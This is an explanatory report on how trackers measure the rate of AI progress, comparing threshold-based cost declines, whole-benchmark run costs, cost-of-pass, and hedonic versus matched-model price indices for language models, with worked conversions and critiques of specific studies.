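# Measuring the rate of AI progress: how trackers of cost and capability differ in method

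## What is a rate of AI progress, and who estimates it?

A rate of AI progress is the speed, usually per year, at which some measured property of AI systems changes. The property may be a price, such as the charge for a given amount of text, or a measure of ability, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Several organisations and research teams, called trackers in this report, publish such rates for large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. They also publish rates for agents, which are language models running in software that lets them act on a computer over many steps. Statisticians need the rates to separate changes in price from changes in quality when they measure economic output. Forecasters use them to estimate when a model will do a job for less money than a person.

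Published rates differ widely. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted prices of individual models fell about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, the research institute that published Roodman's report, was up to 900-fold a year for some scores. Something that cost $100 would cost $93 a year later at Zhu's rate and less than $8 at Roodman's.

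The periods overlap, but both figures could be correct. The 7% measures how a model's price changed after it went on sale, while Roodman's thirteenfold fall measures the price of a given level of performance from any model. The price of that performance can fall sharply even if no seller cuts prices, because a new model can match an old one's performance at a lower price.

### The quantities behind the word

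Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers sell access by the million tokens, and they commonly post one price for the tokens a customer sends (input) and a higher one for those the model produces (output). A tracker has to blend the two to get a single list price. Zhu counts three parts input to one part output, so a model priced at $2 for input and $10 for output counts as $4 per million tokens. Equal weights would make it $6. A model can also have more than one posted price. Zhu found three for one model at its release: the developer's launch discount, the developer's price as an aggregator recorded it, and the prices of resellers. List prices also leave out private contracts and the discounts for batched or repeated requests. The effective price is what buyers actually paid divided by the tokens they used, and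 it can move quite differently from the list price.

A price per token doesn't measure what the tokens achieve, so trackers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, as a multiple-choice exam that covers physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. A tracker can pick a score on such a test, say 75%, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

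That cost can again be measured per token or for the whole test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the cost of the whole test, which is the number of tokens a model used multiplied by the price per token. The difference matters most for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a question, while a newer one costs $4 per million and needs 5,000. The token price has fallen by 60%, but the cost of a question has doubled from one cent to two.

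Cost per task extends the idea to work that can fail. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs $4 on average, provided the buyer can spot failures at no cost. Two series labelled "cost per task" may measure different things, because some leave out the success rate. Zhu's per-task price, for example, multiplies the posted price by the number of output tokens a model uses on a fixed set of tests, and adjusts for capability in a separate step.

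The remaining quantities concern ability alone. The simplest is the best score that any model has reached on one benchmark. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so once the best models all score near that limit, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. A score overstates a model's ability if the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination.

Even a clean test score is an awkward measure of progress. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone yields 25%. A ten-point gain also represents more progress near the top of the scale than in the middle, because a model that goes from 89% to 99% eliminates ten in every eleven of its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 60% eliminates one in five. Gundlach and colleagues convert each score Y, written as a proportion, to its logit, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which has no upper limit. On that scale,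 the step from 89% to 99% is 2.5 and the step from 50% to 60% is only 0.4.

Because single benchmarks saturate, some trackers combine many of them into one capability score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed for comparisons over periods too long for any one test to cover. The time horizon serves the same purpose, but it measures the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take minutes or many hours to finish a two-hour task.

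"Frontier" means the best models at a given date in work on ability, and the cheapest way to get each level of performance in work on price. A small model can therefore be on the price frontier without being near the best. Gundlach and colleagues construct their price frontier by dropping every model for which an earlier one offered a better score at a lower price.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Zhu computes intervals by redrawing the sample of price listings 4,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each model's ECI. For example, o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, has an ECI of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. These intervals cover only the errors that the researchers modelled.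 Using a different benchmark or starting month can move a rate outside its interval, which is one reason the narrow intervals of two careful estimates may not overlap.

### Converting one rate into another

Trackers report the same change as a factor, a logarithm, a percentage or a halving time, so readers need to convert figures to one of these forms before comparing them. For a falling price, the yearly factor F is last year's price divided by this year's. The log rate is ln F, the natural logarithm of F, and the percentage fall is 1 − 1/F. After t years at this rate, the price is 1/F^t of its starting level, so it has halved when F^t = 2. The halving time is therefore ln 2 / ln F years, or 12 ln 2 / ln F months.

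The thirteenfold fall in price over a year has a log rate of ln 13, or about 2.56. The price drops by 1 − 1/13, or about 92%, and its halving time is 12 ln 2 / ln 13, or about 3.2 months. For a quantity that grows, F is this year's value divided by last year's, and the same formula gives the doubling time. For example, something that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly factor F | Log rate, ln F | Percentage fall | Halving time |
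|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 7% | 119 months |
| 1.67 | 0.51 | 40% | 16 months |
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 12 months |
| 5 | 1.61 | 80% | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 3.6 months |
| 13 | 2.56 | 92% | 3.2 months |
| 900 | 6.80 | 99.9% | 1.2 months |

Percentages are the most familiar of these forms and the most misleading when change is fast. Falls of 90% and 99% look similar, but they are tenfold and hundredfold falls. Percentages also don't add up over time. A price that falls 40% a year for two years has fallen 64%, not 80%. Economists prefer log rates because they do add. Log rates also make it easy to change the period. Roodman also gives the thirteenfold fall as about 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous price, so four quarters leave 0.53^4, or 7.9%. The inverse of that is 12.7, which rounds to 13.

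Zhu converts a price change over a period longer or shorter than a year into a yearly rate by dividing the total change in the log of the price index by the number of months and multiplying by twelve. This causes no problems over 18 months, but over a very short period it amounts to a forecast. A 30% drop in two months converts to an 88% annual decline, which will occur only if the price drops another 30% in each of the next five two-month periods.

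Each end of an interval also needs converting separately, and the conversion can make the interval's width easier to see. A log rate between 0.1 and 0.9 is equivalent to a fall of 10% to 59% a year, or a halving time from almost seven years down to nine months.

Points on a capability index can't be meaningfully converted into a yearly factor or a doubling time, because the result would depend on where the index puts zero as much as on the models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the institute scaled the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The 20-point gap between them is therefore Epoch's choice too. Dividing 150 by 130 suggests a rise of 15%, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same test results would give a rise of 67%. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Epoch states the ECI's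 trend in points per year.

If the best models gained twice as many ECI points in one year as in another, that ratio does not depend on where the scale's zero lies or how large a point is. It does depend on how the scale spaces the models, which a ranking from weakest to strongest does not determine. To give the points a concrete meaning, Epoch converts each ECI value into the score a model with that value should get on each benchmark. The curve relating ECI to the score is S-shaped, so a ten-point increase can bring a large gain on one benchmark and almost none on another where models already score near the maximum.

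The time horizon avoids this difficulty because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so a doubling time for it makes sense. But the doubling refers to the length of the tasks. It does not establish whether a model that can handle a four-hour task is twice as able as one that can handle only two-hour tasks.

### Who collects what

Epoch AI collects the widest range of data. Its public database holds benchmark scores, release dates and, for some tests, the number of tokens each model used. It also gathers data on data centres, chip sales and AI companies. In November and December 2026, it published work on topics ranging from Anthropic's spending on computing to whether people can recognise AI-generated images. The ECI and Roodman's price estimates both come from Epoch AI, which discloses that Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI.

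METR, a research organisation that evaluates how much AI agents can do on their own, developed the time horizon measure. It calculates this from records of how long skilled people take to complete tasks and how often agents succeed at them. It also surveys technical workers about how AI affects their output. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies supply it with access and tokens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body and one of METR's partners, runs its own tests of leading models, including hacking tasks.

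Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models and the providers that sell them. It runs models through a set of tests to produce its Intelligence Index, and records how many tokens the tests use and how much they cost. The trade press uses its data. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) presents its index scores alongside its costs per task. The site also lists current token prices, but researchers who want past prices recover them from old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive.

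MIT FutureTech, Gundlach and colleagues' group, compiled a record of what it cost to run whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. It combined the lowest price available for each model with Epoch's token counts.

Academic price indices have a broader aim, because a statistical agency needs one figure for a market that includes both cheap and expensive models. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and linked some of them to 4,605 benchmark scores. According to Zhu, the OECD builds comparable indicators from model prices, providers and characteristics.

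Marketplaces and payment firms have records of what customers chose, which all these groups lack. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many competing models, can count the tokens that go to each. Economists have used usage data from OpenRouter and from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Payment firms see how much their business customers spend with AI vendors, but not necessarily how many tokens the money bought.

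These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Gundlach and colleagues and Zhu both take their price histories from archived Artificial Analysis pages and their scores from Epoch's database. Epoch ran only 23% of the tests behind Zhu's scores, while 34% came from outside leaderboards, 26% came from the companies that built the models, and 17% had no recorded source. An error in the shared data would affect both studies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that made their own measurements.

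## How fast does a fixed benchmark score get cheaper?

The steepest published estimates of falling AI prices come from the threshold method. A researcher fixes a benchmark score, sorts the models that reach it by release date, and keeps each model that is cheaper than all earlier ones. These models set the lowest price of that score at each date. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices against time, and the slope is the log rate. The lowest price to date can only fall or stay level, so the method will show some decline in any market where a cheaper model occasionally appears.

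### From one test to six

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published in November 2024 on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave an early estimate. It identified the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 the only such model was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

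Appenzeller drew a line that fell tenfold a year and judged it a fairly good match for these prices, rather than fitting a line to them. The search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Appenzeller warned that it may have missed cheaper models. Appenzeller also warned that developers can train a model on MMLU, by accident or on purpose. As an investor, Appenzeller has reasons to favor a steep decline, but Epoch AI's data support the estimate. A line through the nine prices that Epoch AI later listed for GPT-3's score on MMLU falls about twelvefold a year.

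That list belongs to a study from 2025, in which Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems, a coding test called HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. It used as a threshold every score that had been a record when a model first reached it, and it reported a rate wherever at least four prices remained. The rates ran from ninefold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. Six prices produced that figure:

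| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 27-fold a year between the first and last data points. The fitted line gives a steeper rate, forty-fold a year, because it also uses the prices in between, which had dropped almost all the way by May 2024. Forty-fold is a fair average for the whole series, but it doesn't describe any part of it well. Most of the decline happened in eleven weeks that spring, when the price went from $6 to $0.13, and it hardly moved over the next seven months.

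The 900-fold figure is much more fragile. It is based on four prices Epoch AI had for GPT-4o's level on the same benchmark, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The line fitted to these prices falls about 53-fold in seven months, which would be 900-fold if that pace lasted a full year. Without the last price, which is for a small Microsoft model called Phi 4, the fitted line falls about 30-fold a year. The lowest rate in the range, ninefold a year, is based on six prices over 18 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval.

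The 21 trends also draw on only 36 distinct prices, and Phi 4's $0.12 is the final point in nine of them. If Phi 4, a small model, did better on benchmarks than in use, almost half of the results would be affected. Epoch AI acknowledged the general problem, noting that training with benchmarks in mind seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price falls began. When Epoch left out prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch attributed this to a recent acceleration that might not persist.

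### Pricing the whole test

Rates based on token prices don't account for changes in token use. Suppose a model uses a million tokens on a benchmark at $10 per million, so the run costs $10. A newer model gets the same score at $1 per million but uses four times as many tokens, so its run costs $4. The token price has fallen by a factor of 10, but the cost of the run has fallen by a factor of only 2.5.

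Zhang, Toomey and Jang (2026), in *Razavi-Bench*, gave 73 models the same 50 questions about analog electronic circuits and priced the answers. Within each question, full-credit answers became more expensive over time because answers lengthened faster than tokens got cheaper. The median price of a full-credit answer still fell from $0.052 to $0.039, because cheaper models had become able to earn full credit.

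Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced whole benchmark runs, from April 2024 to November 2025, on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. They added a new entry whenever a model's price changed, so GPQA Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models and SWE-bench Verified has 21 for 19.

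Instead of following one score at a time, they fitted a single equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The β₁ term accounts for higher scores costing more, so β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. Unlike the threshold method, the equation uses data from every score level, but it assumes that cost falls equally fast at all of them.

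Their main sample contains only models on the price-performance frontier. For example, it excludes a model that scored 70% for $5 if an earlier one had scored 72% for $4. The table gives the factor by which the cost of a run at a given score fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. A factor below 1 would mean the cost rose.

| Benchmark | Frontier, all models | Frontier, open-weight only | Every model | Every open-weight model |
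|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

The headline result, a five- to tenfold fall per year, comes from the first column. It is closer to Roodman's thirteenfold figure than to the 2025 study's median of 50. The intervals for science and mathematics overlap, so the gap between 5.3 and 11.7 may be chance. The interval for software engineering is based on only 13 prices and runs from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that these data are consistent with no progress. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the equation treats each price as an independent observation, although several prices may belong to one model,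 with one score and one token count.

Some of the data cleaning also affects the result. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, and price increases, which they attributed mostly to cheap platforms dropping old models. Removing increases can only make the measured fall steeper, although the effect on the frontier should be small if a newer, cheaper model was available by then. The SWE-bench Verified result is biased in the other direction. Much of the cost there comes from cached tokens, which are text that the model has already processed and that providers sell at a discount. The researchers had no record of past cache prices, so they applied current ones to every date and missed any fall in them.

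### Three explanations for the gap

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower cost declines than the 2025 study: they counted tokens, covered a later period, and had many more models. Only the third reason is convincing, and it better explains why the 2025 study's rates varied so widely than why they were so high.

Token use can differ greatly between individual models, as the example of the $10 and $4 runs shows. For this reason, Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, which use the most tokens, from its price trends. It also recalculated six trends using the cost of running the test. The largest discrepancy was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the test fell 200-fold. This twofold difference is much smaller than the ninefold gap between the median of 50 and the estimate of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond. Heavy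 token use by a new model also has a limited effect on a record of lowest costs, because a model that costs more to run than an older one with the same score never enters the record.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the technology's earliest days, which their data miss, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Epoch AI's median rate of decline quadrupled when it excluded the early prices, so a sample that begins in April 2024 should show a faster fall. Appenzeller's estimate of a tenfold fall per year, which goes back to 2021, shows no rapid start either.

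The studies' different end dates are a more plausible explanation for the gap between their rates. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the price study covered April 2023 to March 2025, although its oldest listed price dates from November 2021. The MIT data run for another eight months. If prices fell more slowly during 2025, the longer series would show a lower average rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues remarked in a LessWrong forum post, which used prices from May and July 2025, that the overall trend already seemed to be slowing. Fitting the trend separately before and after March 2025 would test this.

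Epoch AI fitted each trend to between four and nine prices, while the frontier sample for GPQA Diamond has 53. With so few prices per trend, a single release like Phi 4 can change the rate from 30-fold to 900-fold, so a wide range of rates is to be expected. But this scatter should make rates too low about as often as too high, so it does little to explain a median of 50. Epoch also argued that it was unlikely to have missed models cheap enough to alter the trends, because the cheapest models at any level tend to be well known.

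The two studies also chose prices differently, which should have pushed their results in the opposite direction from the three reasons. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports that providers' prices for the same model often differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI used the developer's own price or, where the developer did not sell access, the median across providers. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price. For a model with many competing hosts, the lowest price can be far below the median, so the MIT series should have fallen further as such models joined the frontier.

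### High scores and low scores

A more convincing explanation is that the two studies tracked different score levels. Gundlach and colleagues divided the models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score and fitted a trend to the cheapest models in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but 1.7-fold in the bottom one, and their single estimate of 5.3-fold blends these different rates. The thresholds in the 2025 study had all been records when models first reached them, so the top band is the proper comparison for a recent one. Using that band closes most of the gap between the studies, leaving estimates of 31-fold and 50-fold a year.

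It is less clear why high scores should get cheaper faster. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, may do more for capable models. The age of a score may also matter. The first model to reach a score is often large and expensive, and the price drops sharply as cheaper models follow. An older score has already had this drop. GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond cost $0.13 per million tokens in May 2024, when the MIT price series was a month old, which left little room for the price to fall. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this explanation in the LessWrong post, where they wrote that data on earlier models might show the same steep decline at lower scores.

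The time since a score was new can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI found that prices at the older levels also fell faster after January 2024. Either way, a 31-fold rate applies to the price of a result that only the best models could achieve until recently, not to AI in general.

The circuit questions are a newer example, and they show how much the rate of price decline depends on the exact score threshold. For each score, Zhang and colleagues found the month when a model first reached it, then compared the cheapest model that reached it that month with the cheapest one in November 2026.

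| Score on the circuit questions | First reached | Cost of the test then | Cost in November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | December 2025 | $2.41 | $0.22 | 11-fold |
| 70% | December 2025 | $2.41 | $0.93 | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | February 2026 | $19.27 | $2.73 | 7.1-fold |
| 90% | June 2026 | $79.33 | $4.77 | 17-fold |

Gemini 3 Flash set the starting price for both 60% and 70%. The falls differ by a factor of four only because a very cheap later model scored between the two thresholds. At 90% the cost fell 17-fold in five months, or about 850-fold a year. That rate is close to the top of the 2025 range, and again it comes from extrapolating a few months of rapid change to a full year. Zhang and colleagues priced every model, old or new, at the list prices of 10 November 2026, so their figures reflect the replacement of one model by another but not any price cuts on older models.

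### The frontier and everything else

Restricting the analysis to the frontier by itself makes the estimated fall in cost much faster. When every model is included, the estimate drops from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on the mock AIME, and from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues explain this by developers' different aims. A model built for speed, or for a skill the benchmark doesn't measure, looks like poor value on that benchmark.

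The filter probably accounts for part of the difference between the columns. It keeps an overpriced model from April 2024, because no earlier model could beat it, but drops an equally overpriced one from 2025. Removing poor-value models mainly from the later months makes the trend steeper.

Both samples are valid, but they measure different things. The frontier rate is the saving available to a buyer who cares only about this benchmark and switches whenever something cheaper appears. A buyer who stays with one supplier, or needs qualities that the test does not measure, will save less. Price indices are meant to cover the whole market, and they fall more slowly still. Zhu's hedonic index, for instance, falls by 0.51 a year in natural logs, a factor of about 1.7.

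In the LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues applied two methods to the same set of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The lowest price within bands of scores fell between 7-fold and 28-fold a year, with an average of about 12. A regression on all the models with middling scores gave a fall of 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Since the models were the same, the choice of method alone accounts for a factor of three or more.

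They also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Both this post and the 2025 study averaged the two, giving input prices three times the weight of output prices. Most of the tokens that reasoning models use are output, so the blended price overstates how quickly these models are getting cheaper.

### How much is due to better algorithms?

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, sellers accept smaller profits, or models need less computation to do the same work. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the last cause. They began with open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any host that charges much more will lose business to another. The price frontier for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME.

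They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Rahman had estimated that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43 (1/0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives 3.2 for science, and the same adjustment gives 3.3 for mathematics, measured on the mock AIME. They concluded that algorithmic progress makes models about three times cheaper to run each year. The 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics.

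Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithmic" broadly for this remainder, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a large model for each token. The remainder also includes any errors in the assumptions. If hosts of open-weight models were cutting their margins during these months, or selling at a loss to win customers, the calculation would count that as better algorithms. The contribution of competition among the closed models is just as uncertain. Dividing the overall frontier rate by the open-weight rate gives an estimated factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME.

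The threefold figure also depends on restricting the sample to frontier models. Among all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, so that sample shows no detectable algorithmic progress. The frontier is the more natural place to look for progress because it reflects the best technique at any time, but the filter described above favours a steep decline here too.

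Gundlach and colleagues cite outside support from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it comes to about 1.8-fold a year, well short of threefold. Elsewhere in their paper, Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the 1.7-fold fall in their lowest score band. A yearly factor of about three is a reasonable central estimate for the best open-weight models on these two tests, but it has little independent confirmation so far.

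### The cost of a correct answer

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Stanford researchers Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculated another pair of rates, using the cost of a correct answer instead of the cost of a score. They defined cost-of-pass as the cost of one attempt at a problem divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. For each problem they took the cheapest option, always including a human expert among the options, at up to $20 for an AIME problem and $12 for one from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They then averaged this cost over the problems and tracked the average as ten models came out between May 2024 and early 2025.

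The cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues convert these rates into annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold, which they regard as closer to their own results than the 2025 study's range is. The arithmetic is correct (2^(12/2.6) is 24.5), but the comparison is weak.

One difficulty with Erol and colleagues' measure is that it includes a human expert's fee. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the only model available, they put the average cost of an AIME problem at $2.03, although one attempt by the model cost about two cents. Nearly all of the $2.03 must be the expert's $20 fee, charged on the roughly one problem in ten that the model could not solve. The average therefore falls mainly when a model solves a problem that previously needed a person. That is useful to measure, but it reflects ability, valued at a tutor's wage, more than the price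 of AI.

The other difficulty is that Erol and colleagues fitted the curve cost = a × e^(−bt) + c, and their halving time applies only to the first term. If the cost starts at $10 and c is $2, a 24.5-fold yearly fall in the remaining $8 brings the total down to $2.33, a fall of 4.3 times. On the AIME, the total cost fell faster than the halving time implies. The average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o, the first model in the sample, and $2.03 or lower by the release of o3-mini less than nine months later, a fall of at least 6.9 times. Halving every 7.1 months, or falling 3.23-fold a year, would have produced a fall of only 2.3 times. The two are compatible only if c is negative or the curve fits the data badly, so 3.23-fold a year is not a sound estimate of how fast the cost of solving these problems fell.

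## Why do price indices show a slower fall?

A price index averages price changes over everything on sale, while the threshold method tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a set level of capability. Zhu's two indices for AI models fall far more slowly than most threshold estimates. Both use posted prices from the same collection, but one falls 7% a year and the other about 40% because they handle new models differently.

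### What happens when a new model arrives

A matched-model index compares each product's price only with the same product's earlier price. A new product has no earlier price, so its arrival leaves the index unchanged. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what quality is worth, so it can compare a new product with an old one.

Suppose a market has one leading model at a time. Model A has a capability of 1 on some scale and costs $10 per million tokens. After six months, model B replaces it at the same price with a capability of 2, and model C follows with a capability of 3. Each model's price falls by 2% while it is on sale. Suppose also that among the smaller models sold alongside them, which are not in the table, each extra point of capability doubles the price.

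| Date | Model | Capability | Price | Matched-model index | Hedonic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | A | 1 | $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| June, year 1 | A | 1 | $9.80 | 98 | 98 |
| July, year 1 | B | 2 | $10.00 | 98 | 50 |
| December, year 1 | B | 2 | $9.80 | 96 | 49 |
| January, year 2 | C | 3 | $10.00 | 96 | 25 |
| June, year 2 | C | 3 | $9.80 | 94 | 24.5 |

The matched-model index falls 6%, the sum of the small price cuts. The hedonic index falls by three quarters because buyers end up with a model that would have cost four times as much at the first January's prices.

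The regression behind a hedonic index of this kind is

log p = α + βθ + δ_t

p is the posted price of a model in month t, and θ is the model's capability. The coefficient β is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability, estimated by comparing models of different capability on sale in the same month. In the example, β is ln 2, or 0.69. The month effect δ_t takes one value each month for all models on sale. It measures how far the price of a given capability has moved since the first month, so the series of month effects is the log of the index. The constant α sets the starting level, and an error term, omitted here, covers the part of each price that the equation doesn't explain. When B arrives in July, p is the same as in January but θ is one point higher, so δ_t must be 0.69 lower, which means the index has halved.

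A matched-model index would also have recorded the halving if A had stayed on sale and its seller had cut the price to $5 when B appeared. In a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain that software price indices have long relied on such discounts. Competition should push the price of an old version down by as much as the new features are worth. The method fails when sellers leave old list prices unchanged. Zhu cites work by Byrne and colleagues, who found that a matched-model index understated the fall in microprocessor prices once the posted prices of existing chips stopped moving.

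Hedonic adjustment does not always make a price index fall faster, however. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a 2021 paper on television prices in which a strict matched-model index fell 1.38% a year faster than the official, hedonically adjusted index.

### A decline in three steps

Only 500 of the models in Zhu's collection had both a usable price and a capability estimate. The main comparisons use 496 of them, from January 2025 to July 2026. Every listing has equal weight, regardless of how many customers use it. Zhu fitted the regression to successive 13-month stretches and kept only the change between the last two months of each, so that the value of capability could vary over time. One more standard deviation of capability was associated with a price 2.2 times as high in the first stretch and 1.6 times as high in the last.

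Over these 18 months, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, and the hedonic index fell by 0.51 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the period, and in the regression that gain is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in price leaves the fall of 0.51, so better models account for the hedonic index's whole decline.

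The decline was also uneven, with September 2025 contributing 29% of the cumulative change, February 2025 20% and May 2025 14%. Models already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002 in any of these months. The movement came with new listings: OpenAI's small models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini in September, GPT-4.1 nano and mini in May, and DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese reasoning model, in February. February's contribution is the least reliable, because eight of its fifteen additions were older models missing from the earlier data. Starting the calculation one month later, which excludes February's change, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

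Zhu found no clear fall in prices from January to July 2026. The monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. If prices had kept falling at the 18-month average rate, the index would have dropped by about 0.30 in those seven months, which is outside the interval. The 0.51 therefore averages a steep fall in 2025 with flat prices in the first seven months of 2026, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

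The gap between the two indices also depends on the period. Zhu's main finding is that quality-adjusted prices fell seven times as fast as the matched-model index shows. A single regression over February 2024 to July 2026 gives a hedonic fall of 0.26 a year, against 0.15 for matched models, a ratio of less than two. The interval around the 0.26 includes zero. The regression also assumes that the value of capability stayed constant, which is doubtful given how much it changed. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat "seven times" as a general property of the market.

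### Uncertain capability scores

Researchers estimate capability from test scores, and the rate they find depends on how they handle the error in those estimates. Some models have been tested on many benchmarks and others on only a few, so the least certain estimate has a standard error about a hundred times that of the most certain. Zhu compared three ways of handling this error.

For the version of the index chosen in advance, Zhu draws 20 possible capability values for each model from the range that its scores allow, calculates the index once for each set of draws, and combines the results. The values are drawn without using price data, so they add scatter that weakens the measured link between capability and price. This reduces the estimate of β to about 61% of its value when the regression uses the best capability estimate for each model. With a smaller β, the index assigns less value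 to the same improvement in models, so it falls more slowly.

Taking each best estimate as exact gives a rate of 0.89 a year. The third treatment, regression calibration, moves uncertain estimates towards the average capability of models that appeared in the same month, and gives 0.75. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right for these data. The first treatment is known to bias the rate downward, so its 0.51 is better understood as a low estimate than a central one, provided the benchmarks are sound.

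### Six suspect benchmarks

That condition may not hold. Zhu's capability scale links older and newer models through ten anchor benchmarks on which both have been tested. Zhu checked whether each anchor worked the same way for models released in different years. If newer models do better on one test than older models of the same estimated capability, they may have been trained on its questions. Nine anchors had enough data for this check, and Zhu flagged six of them: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, a set of school science questions.

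The flags don't prove contamination, because models from different years also differ in what their developers trained them to do. A more direct check would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication. That comparison isn't possible for seven of the ten anchors, because they are older than nearly every model in the data.

Removing the six flagged anchors barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the price index much more. The rank correlation between the scales with and without these anchors is 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order.

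| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
|---|---|---|
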